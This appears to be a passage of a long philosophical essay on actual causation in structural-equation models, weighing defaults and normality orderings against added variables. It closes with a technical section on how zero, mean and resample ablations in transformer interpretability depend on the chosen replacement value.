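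Gallow agrees with McDonald that fully mediating variables are inessential, and he requires a model to remain apt when we remove inessential variables. But he also keeps defaults, and in *Causation, Production, and Dependence* they are part of the causal model itself. McDonald concedes that theories with defaults or norms have an advantage for anyone convinced that the antidote in the staged assassination was not a cause, because those theories can imply this and hers cannot without a new definition. She thinks this kind of case may be the only reason to prefer Gallow's theory to her own.

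## Whether adding variables can always replace defaults

Adding a variable for whether the poison is neutralised stops the bogus antidote from counting as a cause, but the antidote in the staged assassination still counts as one. Whether this difference is peculiar to the two stories depends on what added variables can do in general. Halpern works out much of this in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*.

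### What an added variable may change

Halpern first separates refining a model from changing it. Suppose we take the model in which Suzy's rock hits first and add a second route by which Billy's throw breaks the bottle. Billy's throw then becomes a cause, but only because the new model describes a different situation. To exclude this, Halpern requires a conservative extension. M′ is a conservative extension of M if it keeps all of M's variables and, for every old variable X and every setting w of the other old variables W,

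- [W ← w](X = x) is true in M′ exactly when it is true in M.

He proves that the two models then give the same answer to every "what if" question that involves only the old variables. He compares the new variables to details that become visible under a better magnifying glass.

Such details can distinguish stories that defaults cannot. In an example from Brad Weslake, three switches A, B and C can each be set to -1, 0 or 1, and a lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. A is at 1, and B and C are at -1. The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition counts A's position as a cause of the lamp being on, although it seems irrelevant, because if we move B to 1, the lamp is on with A at 1 and off with A at 0.

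Halpern then gives a second story in which the lamp is on if at least one position is empty. With three switches and three positions, a position is empty exactly when at least two switches share one, so the equation is the same as in the first story. But A's position now seems to matter, because the lamp is on because position 0 is empty, and A could have filled it. Halpern adds variables for whether two switches share each position in the first story, and for whether each position is empty in the second. The definition then matches intuition in both. He notes that defaults don't solve this problem, and it is hard to see how they could, since the switches and their positions are the same in both stories.

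### Verdicts that keep reversing

If adding one variable can reverse a verdict, adding another might reverse it again. Halpern proves that the verdict can keep reversing without end as variables are added. Suppose a fan and a radio are both on and are causally unrelated.

1. Add X, which is 1 if the radio's own power supply works, as it does. If it failed, the radio would draw power through the fan's circuit, so "Radio on = X or Fan on". The extension is conservative, because X stays at 1 whatever we do to the fan. But the fan's being on is now a cause of the radio's being on, with X = 0 in the witness.
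2. Add Y, which copies X. The radio is now off if the fan is off and X and Y are both 0, or if the fan is on and X and Y differ. This is conservative too, because X and Y differ only if someone intervenes on one of them. The fan stops being a cause. A witness would have to set both X and Y to 0, but clause (b) lets X alone return to 1, and then the radio goes off with the fan on.

Adding two more variables makes the fan a cause and then a non-cause again, and so on. The construction works for any two events that both occur and are independent of each other.

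Halpern finds this "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters in practice, because the new variables make a difference only when they take abnormal values. He proves that an event represented by a single variable cannot go from non-cause to cause if:

- the definition includes the normality ordering;
- the new model is a conservative extension, and it compares situations produced by interventions on old variables with the actual situation in the same way as before;
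- no situation in which a new variable departs from its equation is at least as normal as the actual one.

Under these conditions, adding a variable can change a candidate from a cause to a non-cause, but adding more variables cannot make it a cause again. A candidate that combines several events can change from a non-cause to a cause once, but it still cannot go from cause to non-cause and back.

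Halpern admits that the third condition is strong. It fails in ordinary preemption, where an assassin's poisoning counts as a cause only once we add a variable for the backup's poisoning. The witness, in which nobody poisons the drink, violates the equation for the backup's variable, yet it is more normal than what happened. If the third condition held here, adding that variable could never give us the right verdict. The theorem therefore rules out changes in verdict from obscure additions like X and Y, but not from variables that a good model needs.

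### Which verdicts an added variable can remove

Another of Halpern's theorems shows that adding variables can replace one change to the definition of causation. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. The original 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition had a weaker clause (b) and counted A's loading as a cause of the death. The 2005 version corrects this, but so does keeping the 2001 version and adding a variable for whether B fires the gun that A loaded. The theorem covers any candidate cause represented by a single variable. If the 2001 version counts it as a cause and the 2005 version doesn't, there is a conservative extension of the model in which the 2001 version no longer counts it as one.

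He has no such theorem for normality, and he suspects that normality may solve some problems that adding variables cannot, however many are added. His own results confirm this, although he does not draw the conclusion. Suppose a witness holds every off-path variable at its actual value.

- Clause (a) is a "what if" statement about old variables, so it stays true in every conservative extension.
- Clause (b) involves only actual values, so it holds automatically.

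So the candidate remains a cause under the 2005 definition no matter how many variables we add, and the same reasoning applies to the 2015 definition. The antidote in the staged assassination has such a witness, with the poison left in place. A conservative extension cannot exclude that witness, which Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering can do.

A witness with non-actual values is easier to remove. Halpern's proof adds a variable N that is 1 if the candidate cause occurs and the off-path variables have the values they take in the witness, and it adjusts the outcome's equation so that the witness fails. The construction relies only on the witness containing a non-actual value, so it seems to apply well beyond the theorem. For the bogus antidote, it produces exactly the variable for neutralised poison. For two simultaneous throws, it produces

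- N = Billy throws and not Suzy throws
- Shatters = Suzy throws or N

and Billy's throw stops being a cause of the shattering. The method that removes a bogus cause removes a real one just as easily.

Halpern also defends normality with a voting example from Jonathan Livengood. Jack, a Republican, and Jill, a Democrat, stay home, and the Republican wins by a huge margin. Under the 2005 definition, both abstentions are causes of the victory, because either of them could have tipped a closer election by voting Democrat. With the normality ordering, only Jill's abstention is a cause, since it would be very abnormal for Jack to vote Democrat. A modeller could get the same verdict by treating firm party preferences as fixed conditions outside the model. Halpern considers this too blunt because preferences come in degrees, so the example supports normality mainly as a way of grading causes.

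### Every added variable has a counterpart

Isomorphism further limits what adding variables can do. If we add a variable to one of two isomorphic models, we can add a counterpart to the other by translating the new variable's equation, and any equations that change because of it, in the same way as the rest. The enlarged models are still isomorphic. Neither Halpern nor McDonald states this, but it follows from the definition of isomorphism. Adding a variable therefore distinguishes two situations with isomorphic models only if its counterpart is inaccurate or not apt in the other situation, so this approach relies on the rules for apt models.

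In the simultaneous throws case, the variable N above corresponds to neutralised poison. We can read it as "Billy's rock hits the window alone". The equations then seem accurate, because if Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had not hit, the window would have survived.

Evident Mediation, McDonald's rule that a model must include all partially mediating variables, does not exclude this counterpart. Whether a variable partially mediates depends only on the equations, so a variable partially mediates exactly when its counterpart does. If both models are accurate and the rule requires neutralisation in one, it requires "hits alone" in the other.

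McDonald could reply that a cause needs only one apt model to reveal it. A mirror-image model has a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits alone, and in that model Billy's throw is a cause. But this model has a counterpart too. Let "Plain" be 1 if the coffee contains neither poison nor antidote:

- Plain = Assassin refrains and no antidote
- Survives = Antidote or Plain

The actual value of "plain" is 0. If we hold it there and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so the bogus antidote is a cause after all. McDonald therefore has to find something wrong with "plain" that isn't also wrong with "neutralised".

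Distinctness, the rule that different variables must represent independent events, doesn't easily settle the question. Coffee that contains the bodyguard's antidote can't be plain, so "plain" needs some unmentioned possibility, such as a waiter who swaps the cups. But "neutralised" also needed an extra possibility, a second source of poison.

A more promising reply is that neutralisation is a chemical reaction, while "plain" only reports that two things are absent. Halpern likewise recommends variables that describe the mechanism, though he calls this a heuristic, not a general recipe. But he accepts "structuring" variables with no physical analogue, and he counts those for the lamp among them. A rule strict enough to exclude "plain" might exclude them too.

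### Hall's pair of neuron diagrams

Hall's paired examples, a preemption and a short circuit, are a harder test because each model already has a variable for every neuron. McDonald discusses only the staged assassination when reporting Blanchard and Schaffer's view of short circuits. In both diagrams of the simplified version of Hall's pair, C affects G along two routes, one through B and one through D and F. G stimulates E in the preemption and inhibits it in the short circuit.

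An obvious addition is a variable for the signal along each connection. Each signal passes on the state of the neuron that sends it. The models remain isomorphic, because we can translate one into the other by swapping the two values of each signal from D, F or G, just as we already do for those neurons.

The analogue of neutralisation is a variable K for whether B blocks a stimulation that F sends to G:

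| | Short circuit | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Added variable | K = F and B | K = B and not F |
| G | G = F and not K | G = F or K |
| Meaning of K = 1 | B blocks F's stimulation of G | B alone stimulates G |
| Actual value of K | 1 | 1 |

K partially mediates between F and G in both diagrams. Blocking may sound more like an event than stimulating alone does, but that is weak support for calling one variable apt and the other not. Even if we reject the second variable, C still counts as a cause in the short circuit, because its witness holds D and F at their actual values and no conservative extension can remove it. The remaining options are to reject the original variables, change the definition or accept the verdict.

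### Hall's demand for stable verdicts

Hall requires that a verdict still hold when we add variables to the model, a condition he calls extendability. Blanchard and Schaffer call the same requirement Stability. Hall also objects when theorists block a counterexample by insisting that causal claims are relative to a model.

In a simplified form of one of Hall's examples, A makes B fire and, separately, D makes E fire. A modeller replaces the variable for A with X, which is 1 if A and D are in the same state and 0 otherwise. B then fires if X and D have the same value, so D counts as a cause of B's firing. Hall calls this result "plainly silly", and he thinks it is no better to say that D is a cause relative to this model.

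Halpern replies with a different story that fits the same equations. Nobody asks Betty which party she prefers, but Xavier learns from Carol that Betty and Edward prefer the same one. David reports that Edward is a Democrat, so an official records Betty as a Democrat too. In this story, David's report is a cause of what the official records about Betty.

This is convincing about Betty, but it doesn't make the model suitable for Hall's neurons. If we silence D, the model keeps X at 1 and implies that B falls silent. In fact A would go on making B fire, and X would change to 0. The model is inaccurate, so we can reject it without appealing to stability.

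The fan and radio models are a bigger problem for Hall, because each model in the series conservatively extends the one before. Under the 2005 definition, verdicts cannot stay the same across all such extensions. Hall's demand for stability is reasonable only if it is limited to apt extensions, or if some other definition does better. McDonald suspects that Evident Mediation makes a separate stability condition unnecessary, but leaves the question for another time.

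Hall's pair gives some reason to doubt it. Leave D and F out of both models, so that C affects G directly as well as through B:

| | Preemption | Short circuit |
|---|---|---|
| B | B = C | B = C |
| G | G = B or not C | G = C and not B |
| E | E = G | E = not G |

Under the 2005 definition, C is now a cause in neither diagram. If we add F again, it replaces C in the equation for G. F then fully mediates between C and G, so Evident Mediation does not require us to include it. But C is a cause in both diagrams when F is included. So leaving out a fully mediating variable can change whether C is a cause within a model, although McDonald considers such variables optional and says that omitting them is harmless. C still counts as a cause on her theory, because she requires only one apt model in which it is a cause.

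### Constant verdicts that still need defaults

In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow aims for a theory of causation whose verdicts don't depend on inessential variables. He calls a theory model-invariant if its verdict on whether C caused E never changes when we remove such a variable. He complains that the verdicts of existing theories change when someone merely attends to one more step along a path, or to one more influence on it.

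Gallow starts with a relation he calls production. C produces E if a sequence of variables links them and every variable in it has a deviant value. In Hall's preemption, C, B, G and E all fire, so C produces E whether or not the model includes D and F. In the short circuit, G is silent, so the same chain no longer meets this condition. Production is not model-invariant, because a model may omit the one silent neuron in a chain. Gallow therefore weakens it just enough to make the verdicts constant across models and identifies causation with the weaker relation, so production is sufficient but not necessary for causation.

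Gallow can keep Hall's verdict that C does not cause E only if G is essential. If we omit G from the short circuit, E's equation becomes "B or not F", and C, B and E form an unbroken chain of firing neurons, so C produces E and therefore causes it. If G were inessential, C would also have to be a cause in the full model, the verdict that defaults were supposed to avoid. The problem doesn't arise in Gallow's own example of a short circuit, because the outcome there is a neuron staying silent, and no chain of deviant values can end in a default.

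Model-invariance cannot replace defaults. If we remove matching variables from two isomorphic models, the smaller models are also isomorphic, so a theory can be model-invariant and still fail to distinguish isomorphic models. Gallow accepts Hall's argument on this point, so he builds defaults into his causal models.

### What would settle the matter

A defender of defaults needs to find two situations that differ in what caused what, even though every apt model of either is isomorphic to an apt model of the other. No definition that uses only equations and actual values could then distinguish the two situations, whichever apt models it was applied to. An opponent needs to prove that no such pair exists, that is, that whenever two situations differ in what caused what, at least one has an apt model that isn't isomorphic to any apt model of the other.

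To complete their arguments, both sides need a criterion for apt variables that does not depend on the causal verdicts. Hall's neuron diagrams come close to what the defender of defaults needs, because their models match when we include every neuron and every signal. Whether they match under all apt models depends on variables like K. If "B alone stimulates G" is as good a variable as "B blocks F's stimulation", this way of separating the diagrams fails.

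The opponent's proof would show that equations and actual values contain enough information to tell the cases apart, but Blanchard and Schaffer would still need a definition that uses that information correctly.

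## Whether defaults are an ad hoc addition

The rules for apt variables remain in dispute, but the case against defaults also rests on objections to defaults themselves. In the chapter abstract posted on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Blanchard and Schaffer argue that defaults introduce choices that are unclear and poorly constrained, fail to solve the problems they were meant to solve, and do not fit the most plausible psychological accounts of how norms influence thinking in general. McDonald adds that appealing to norms threatens the idea that what causes what is independent of our minds. These objections do not apply equally to Hall's default states and to Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering.

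### Choosing the ordering to fit the verdict

In a draft that Nappo quotes, Blanchard and Schaffer say that defaults come "close to a free parameter", meaning that a modeller can set them to whatever gives the desired result. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that normality makes it harder to justify a choice of model.

Nappo looks for cases with a clear causal verdict but no clear default. In the first, an automatic switch sends a train through the mountains or along the sea with equal probability. The sea line is blocked, but the switch happens to send the train through the mountains, and it arrives. The switch's position was plainly a cause of the arrival, yet neither position is more frequent or more proper than the other, and neither is a resting state. If we rank the situations by their outcomes instead, the witness, in which the train fails to arrive, is less normal than what happened, and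 the switch's position no longer counts as a cause. Nappo argues that we have to declare the two situations equally normal, and that our only reason is that we already know the causal verdict.

This example is weaker than he thinks. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically obey their equations, and the variable for the train's arrival obeys its equation in both situations. The only other variable is the switch, which is equally likely to take either value. So the story itself gives us a reason to treat the two situations as equally normal.

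In a second example, a train travelling at 250 km/h meets a red light that it would have missed at 225 km/h. The speed was a cause of the stop, although nothing in the story makes either speed more normal. If we treated the two situations as incomparable, as Halpern and Hitchcock do with the poisoned and unpoisoned coffee, the speed would not be a cause. They could reply that two situations are incomparable when considerations conflict, and equally normal when they don't differ in any relevant way. This rule is workable, and we can apply it without first deciding whether the speed was a cause.

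The third example is more damaging. The mountain line is blocked, and engineers activate a system that clears it just before the train comes through. Removing blocks may be rare, but it is part of the engineers' job. Nappo then supposes that they distrust the daily reports about the line, so they activate the system as a routine precaution. The witness, in which they don't activate it, is now less normal than what happened, so the amended definition implies that their action did not cause the train to arrive. But on a day when the line really is blocked, this routine action still prevents an accident.

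Halpern and Hitchcock could look for another sense in which activating the system is abnormal. Nappo objects that they could save any verdict this way. He also thinks their theory predicts that people's verdicts will vary with the kind of normality they have in mind, and he sees no such variation here. He cites no survey of reactions to the example, but it would be surprising if many people thought a routine safety measure could not save a train.

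The engineers' routine raises the same problem as the timer that switches on a street lamp every evening. Hall's account again avoids it, because the engineers' action passes the but-for test, as do the switch's position and the train's speed. Hall also has less freedom in choosing defaults, because we can find out what an unstimulated neuron does before we ask what made it fire. He has more freedom in cases like the assassin's backup, where it isn't clear what counts as being left alone.

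Theories without defaults do not escape the charge either. Suppose that a gardener and the Queen both fail to water some plants, which die:

- Plants die = Gardener does not water and Queen does not water

Nappo says that this model is isomorphic to the one for two simultaneous throws. That is a mistake, because either person alone could have saved the plants, whereas neither child could have saved the window by not throwing. His underlying point still holds, because the two omissions have the same role in the equation. We can avoid blaming the Queen by ranking her watering the plants as abnormal, or by leaving her out of the model because her watering them is not a serious possibility. He points out that both solutions use background assumptions about what is normal.

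A modeller can also get a desired verdict more directly, by choosing which variables to include. The bogus antidote is a cause if we add a variable for active poison, but not if we add one for neutralised poison. Unless there is an independent reason to prefer one variable, choosing between them is as ad hoc as choosing an ordering. McDonald offers Evident Mediation as such a reason, so this reply works better against Blanchard and Schaffer's vague requirement of "essential structure" than against her requirement.

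### Different kinds of normality

Nappo points out that writers on defaults have meant different things by the term, from Maudlin's inertial behaviour to the moral and social rules that interest experimental philosophers. McDonald argues that a complete theory would have to specify which of these matter and how to weigh them when they conflict.

Halpern and Hitchcock have some excuse for not doing this, because they want to represent disagreements among people who weigh norms differently. If people accept the same causal model and still disagree about the causes, a representation of their disagreement has to include something besides the model's variables and equations. Fischer examines this argument for defaults in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*.

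Fischer says the argument can be read as describing how people actually judge causes, or as concerning how they ought to represent their disagreements. On the second reading, it helps that the ordering can accommodate many kinds of norm. But a framework can represent every possible disagreement without being a theory of what causation is.

McDonald's worry about realism is that rules about who may borrow pens from an office would help determine what causes what. Halpern and Hitchcock largely accept this, since they place objectivity in the equations. The worry has less force against Hall, because an unstimulated neuron's silence isn't normative, even though McDonald calls the distinction between default and deviant states a "normative parameter". Hall does let context influence some defaults, which compromises realism somewhat, but much less than letting an office rule determine them would.

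### Experiments on norms and imagination

Blanchard and Schaffer accept that people's sense of what is normal affects what they call a cause, but attribute this to general biases. In the draft that Nappo quotes, they say that defaults have similar effects on judgments of probability, but that nobody would add defaults to the mathematics of probability.

The general habit could arise because broken rules attract attention and it is easy to imagine someone keeping them instead. People would then readily notice what keeping the rule would have changed, and be slower to consider alternatives to what is routine. This fits Kahneman and Miller's observation that people tend to imagine changes to exceptional events. The habit would affect any judgment that involves imagining alternatives, including causal judgments.

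Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser's pen study, published in 2008, is a standard example of the effect. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. On a scale from -3 to 3, eighteen students in an introductory philosophy class agreed on average that the professor caused the problem (2.2) and disagreed that the assistant did (-1.2).

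The receptionist's problem depended equally on both people, and both usually took pens, so neither the equation nor frequency explains the difference. However, the sample was small, and the students may have taken "caused the problem" to mean "was to blame for the problem".

Hitchcock and Knobe try to separate norms from blame in *Cause and Norm* (2009). In one of their stories, a hospital can give a patient a drug only if both a pharmacist and a doctor approve it. The doctor approves it against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. People were more inclined to credit the recovery to the doctor's decision than to the pharmacist's, although nobody is to blame for a recovery. In another story, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch its battery at the same time. Only one of the wires is supposed to touch it, and people tended to pick the other as the cause, which is hard to explain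 by a wish to blame the wire.

In more recent experiments, people say what will cause an outcome that has not happened yet, and they still tend to choose the factor that violates a norm. Blame is a less natural explanation here, because people often base blame on how things turned out.

Psychologists have also tested the role of imagination more directly, by asking people how relevant it is to consider alternatives to an event. These ratings almost perfectly predicted people's causal judgments, even in cases that had seemed to count against this kind of explanation. Causal judgments about both objects and people also changed when the experimenters made alternatives easier to consider without mentioning a broken norm. But when the outcome would have occurred even without the norm violation, people still rated the alternatives to the violation as relevant, though their causal judgments no longer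 followed the same pattern.

These results make it unlikely that blame explains the whole effect. They do not settle whether the effect belongs to the concept of causation, because Halpern and Hitchcock also expect people to focus on normal alternatives. The last result suggests that causal judgments reflect more than how much an event stands out. People seem to combine the alternatives they imagine with what they know about how the outcome depends on each event. Blanchard and Schaffer can accept this and say that a general bias influences which alternatives people imagine, while the concept of causation determines how they use them.

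The last result is also awkward for Halpern and Hitchcock's way of grading causes. Suppose two events occur, each enough for the outcome, and only one breaks a rule. The witness for each is the situation in which neither occurs, so the ordering gives both events the same grade. But there is evidence that the effect of normality depends on the structure of the case, and that people can even favour the normal event when either would have been enough, a preference the ordering does not predict.

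The comparison with probability requires an independent standard for causal judgments. If vivid news reports make people overestimate the number of plane crashes, we can count the crashes. We can't check a judgment of actual causation in the same way, because theories of causation differ on the correct answer. We can at least ask whether people keep a verdict after reflection. Someone who calls the professor the cause may well concede that the assistant contributed, once reminded that the receptionist would have had a pen if the assistant had not taken one. But people keep their verdict on the bogus antidote after such reminders.

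Blanchard and Schaffer's explanation therefore works best when people choose among events that all made a difference. The bogus antidote made no difference, and neither the pen study nor the experiments with the doctor and the wires include a safeguard against a threat that never existed. These studies are good evidence about how people select causes, but they provide little evidence about whether Hall needs defaults.

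A defender of defaults can also argue from the generality of the effect. If defaults guide people's thinking about alternatives in general, we would expect a theory that defines causes in terms of alternatives to include them. But Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering doesn't affect the answers to "what if" questions, only which of those answers can show that something is a cause. To make the argument convincing, the defender would have to show that dependence and normality are parts of a single account of counterfactuals.

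### One ranking instead of two additions

Franz Huber attempts this in *Structural Equations and Beyond*. Huber wants to derive both the equations and the normality ordering from one ranking of possible situations. He uses numerical ranks, as Halpern first did, but interprets them as objective. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is then true if C holds in every lowest-ranked situation in which A holds. In symbols,

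- κ(A and not C) > κ(A)

where the rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any situation in which it is true.

Such a ranking can replace equations if situations that violate them are ranked as far-fetched. Huber illustrates this with a forest where lightning starts fires. A day without a forest fire is more typical than a day with one, but when there is lightning, a fire is more typical than no fire. The most typical situations with lightning therefore include a fire, so the ranking alone implies that there would be a fire if there were lightning.

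Huber proposes two constraints, one relating ranks to equations and the other relating ranks to what actually happened. In its simplest form, the first says that situations that break an equation rank as less typical than situations that obey all of them, and that breaking further equations makes a situation less typical still. Both constraints are based on Lewis's rules for deciding which possible worlds are most similar to ours. Those rules give priority to avoiding widespread violations of law, then to matching the actual facts over as large a region as possible, and then to avoiding small violations. Huber shows that if a model meets both constraints, a single ranking can replace its equations and its normality ranking without changing what the model implies about counterfactuals, laws, causality and actual facts.

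This is a good answer to the complaint that dependence and normality are unrelated, but it does less to stop modellers from choosing ranks to fit their verdicts. In the coffee story, both the actual situation (antidote only) and the witness (poison only) obey the equation for survival. The first constraint therefore doesn't determine which is more typical, and the verdict on the antidote depends on that comparison.

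The simple form of the first constraint also causes a problem for Halpern and Hitchcock's definition. In the story of the assassin with a backup, the witness violates the backup's equation. The constraint would therefore make the witness less normal than what happened, and the assassin's poisoning would no longer be a cause of the death. In the staged assassination, the same reasoning gives the verdict Halpern and Hitchcock want, because poison without an antidote violates the second bodyguard's equation. The same reasoning applies to both stories because their equations match and the constraint refers only to violations of equations.

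Anyone combining this constraint with a theory of actual causes would therefore have to allow exceptions to it or use a different definition. Huber says his result is primarily about counterfactuals, and he doesn't take sides on whether actual causation or causal laws should be central. His work shows that a theory can have a single ranking, but it doesn't yet show that using this ranking leads to correct judgments about causes.

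### Nappo's case against both sides

Nappo rejects both normality rankings and Blanchard and Schaffer's alternative. He argues that rankings don't solve the problem of isomorphism and that no theory built only from structural equations can be complete.

His strongest counterexample develops an idea of Gallow's. Suzy and Billy are throwing a ball to each other across a field. Without their knowledge, engineers have raised a transparent partition between them. Suzy throws, and Billy's dog leaps up and catches the ball just before it reaches the partition. It seems clear that the partition did not keep the ball from Billy, since the ball never touched it. The natural model has three variables:

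- Billy gets no ball = Dog catches or Partition up

All three variables have the value 1. The catch and the partition are both unusual, so the witness, which has neither, is more normal than what happened, and the amended definition counts the partition as a cause. As with the clerk's umbrella, the equation, the actual values and the normality ordering all match those of two simultaneous throws.

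Nappo anticipates the objection that this model leaves out what happened first. He adds variables for whether the ball is in the dog's mouth and whether it hits the partition:

- In mouth = Dog catches
- Hits partition = Partition up and not Dog catches
- Billy gets no ball = In mouth or Hits partition

The partition is not a cause in this model, whatever the ordering, so Nappo is wrong to claim that it still counts as one. The partition matters only if the dog does not catch the ball, so any witness must include that change. With the partition up and no catch, the ball hits the partition and Billy doesn't get it. Nappo stops the test there, but clause (b) also requires that Billy not get the ball when "Hits partition" is returned to its actual value, 0. The ball is then neither in the dog's mouth nor stopped by the partition, so it reaches Billy and the clause fails.

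The counterexample therefore applies only to the three-variable model, which has the same fault as a model of two rock throws that leaves out whose rock hit the bottle. It shows that a normality ordering can't make up for a missing variable, which is a problem for anyone who expects the ordering to resolve every conflict between isomorphic models. It doesn't show that the ordering fails when the variables are well chosen, and Halpern and Hitchcock themselves add variables like the missing one.

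The argument that structural equations are incomplete does not depend on this example. It starts from the question of why our concept of causation would be sensitive to defaults. Nappo suggests that defaults help people separate causes, such as a match, from background conditions, such as oxygen. Philosophers call this horizontal selection, as distinct from vertical selection, which concerns how much detail to include. Horizontal selection is useful because it directs us to things we can change and people we can hold responsible.

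The suggestion also explains why defaults seemed irrelevant in the railway examples. Those stories leave out the weather, the temperature and the engineers' health because we assume that all of these were normal. We have already used normality to help decide what to include. Nappo thinks that when we then have to rank the few remaining events by normality, we invent an ordering to match our judgment.

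He concludes that a model's aptness depends partly on how well it serves the purposes for which people select causes. He contrasts this with a view he attributes to all structural-equation theorists. On that view, speakers agree or disagree about models and have some rules for criticising one another's, but there is no deeper fact about which model is correct. If he is right, the equations cannot be the whole theory, because something outside them has to explain why some models are better than others.

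The equations don't determine which variables a model should include. But Blanchard and Schaffer already combine a definition of actual cause with conditions on apt models, and McDonald states her main condition without referring to anyone's interests. To show that their theories are incomplete, Nappo would have to show that such conditions are insufficient without appeal to practical purposes. His example of the Queen and the gardener gives this some support, since it is hard to say why the Queen is irrelevant without mentioning what people expect of her. The case of neutralised poison gives it less support, because what McDonald requires there depends on the equations and on which added variables would be accurate.

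Nappo's account also leaves the original pair of cases unexplained. Before we can select among the relevant factors, we need to know which factors are relevant. Nappo suggests, only as a sufficient condition, that a factor is relevant if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Neither Billy's throw, when Suzy throws at the same time, nor the bogus antidote meets this condition. He would need another test that counts the throw as relevant and excludes the antidote.

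## How ablation results depend on the replacement value

People who disagree about the bodyguard's antidote can also disagree about which variables belong in the model. Neural networks leave less room for this, because anyone with a copy of a network can read its equations. Researchers can also intervene on it exactly. In an ablation, they replace one component's activation with another value and see how the output changes. But they have to choose that value, and the choice can determine how important the component seems.

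### Components and activations

Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and tokens with higher logits are more probable.

At each position in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP block, which processes the information at one position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel. Each component reads from it, performs a computation and adds the result back. The numbers a component adds on a given input are its activation. Researchers also ablate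 smaller components, such as single neurons inside an MLP block. A circuit is a small part of the network that they think is responsible for a particular behaviour.

Let A(x) be the activation of component A on input x, and let M(x, a) be the network's output on x when we set that activation to a and let everything else run as usual. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three most common methods in essentially this way:

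- Zero ablation: M(x, 0).
- Mean ablation: M(x, m), where m is the average of A(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′.
- Resample ablation: M(x, A(x′)), where x′ is an input drawn at random from the reference set.

The ablation effect is the difference between the normal and ablated outputs. Many researchers pair an input x with an input x′ that differs in only one detail, such as a name. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation, while others treat it as a form of resampling.

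### The same network written in two ways

Suppose a component's activation a is 4 on one input and 6 on another, and the output is y = 2a + 1. On the second input, the output is 13. We can rewrite this network with a′ = a - 5, which is -1 on the first input and 1 on the second, and y = 2a′ + 11. Both versions give the same output on each input. The table shows the ablation effects on the second input.

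| Replacement value | Effect with y = 2a + 1 | Effect with y = 2a′ + 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 13 - 1 = 12 | 13 - 11 = 2 |
| Mean | 13 - 11 = 2 | 13 - 11 = 2 |
| The other input's value | 13 - 9 = 4 | 13 - 9 = 4 |

The two versions are isomorphic, yet zero ablation makes the component look six times as important in the original as in the rewritten version. Zero ablation is a different intervention in each, because zero in the original corresponds to -5 in the rewritten version, and zero in the rewritten version corresponds to 5 in the original.

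The same reasoning works for any one-to-one renaming a′ = g(a). If the output was f(a), it is now f(g⁻¹(a′)), where g⁻¹ undoes the renaming. Replacing a′ with a value r therefore has the same effect as replacing a with g⁻¹(r). An ablation method is sure to give the same result in both versions, whatever f is, only if its replacement values correspond under g:

- For zero ablation, this requires g(0) = 0. The method survives rescaling, such as a′ = 3a, but not shifts.
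- For mean ablation, the renamed mean must equal the mean of the renamed values. This holds for shifts and rescalings, but not in general for curved functions.
- For resample ablation, the replacement is the component's own activation on another input, and we rename it along with all the others. The method therefore survives every one-to-one renaming.

Mean ablation is sometimes less robust than zero ablation. If we rename the activation with a′ = a³, zero stays at zero, so the effect of zero ablation is still 12. But the activations become 64 and 216, and their mean, 140, corresponds to about 5.19 in the original version, so the effect of mean ablation falls from 2 to about 1.6.

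Unlike zero ablation, mean and resample ablation also depend on the reference set. Suppose we add a third input on which a = 10. The mean rises to about 6.7, so mean ablation now increases the output on the second input by about 1.3 instead of reducing it by 2. Resampling from the third input increases it by 8. The component now seems to lower the output, although the network hasn't changed.

### Moving a constant between bias terms

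A real transformer allows shifts like the one from a to a - 5 because it adds constants, called biases, at many points. We can derive an example from the attention heads of GPT-2, a language model from 2019:

1. A head computes a vector, called a value, for each position it can read from, and adds the same bias b to every value.
2. It takes a weighted average of the values, with weights that sum to 1, and multiplies the result by a matrix W.
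3. The layer adds together the outputs of all its heads and one shared bias c, and writes the total to the residual stream.

If we add a vector d to b, the weighted average changes by d whatever the weights are, so the head's output changes by Wd on every input. If we also subtract Wd from c, the total that reaches the residual stream stays the same, so every later component receives the same input and the network's output doesn't change.

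Zero ablation of this head now removes the constant Wd from the stream along with the rest of the head's output. Mean and resample ablation give the same results as before, because their replacement values also contain Wd.

The two biases must enter the stream before any other component reads it. In GPT-2 we can't move a constant from a layer's attention heads to its MLP block, because the MLP block reads the stream after the heads have written to it. We can do this in Pythia, a family of models used in several experiments below, because both read the stream at the same point. Some newer models, including Llama, have no such biases, so we would have to add them. Cubing is harder to arrange because components contribute to the stream by addition, so in practice the worry about labels mostly concerns zero ablation.

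*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's activation on an input into its mean over a reference set and its deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Moving a constant between biases changes the mean but not the deviation. The study still uses zero ablation to test how sensitive the model is to losing a head completely, partly because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It doesn't claim that zero is the only correct choice. The sharper contrast from zero ablation is not necessarily more accurate, because some of it may come from constants that another bias could have supplied.

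### What the mean leaves in place

The constant part of an activation can carry information that the network uses. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this with tiny transformers built by Tracr, which compiles a program into a network's weights. Since we know the program, we should know which connections belong to the correct circuit.

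One of the programs reports, at each position in a string, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. This calculation requires the position, which one connection from the input to an attention head supplies. The position information is the same in every string, so resampling the connection from another string leaves it intact, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the same connection seem essential.

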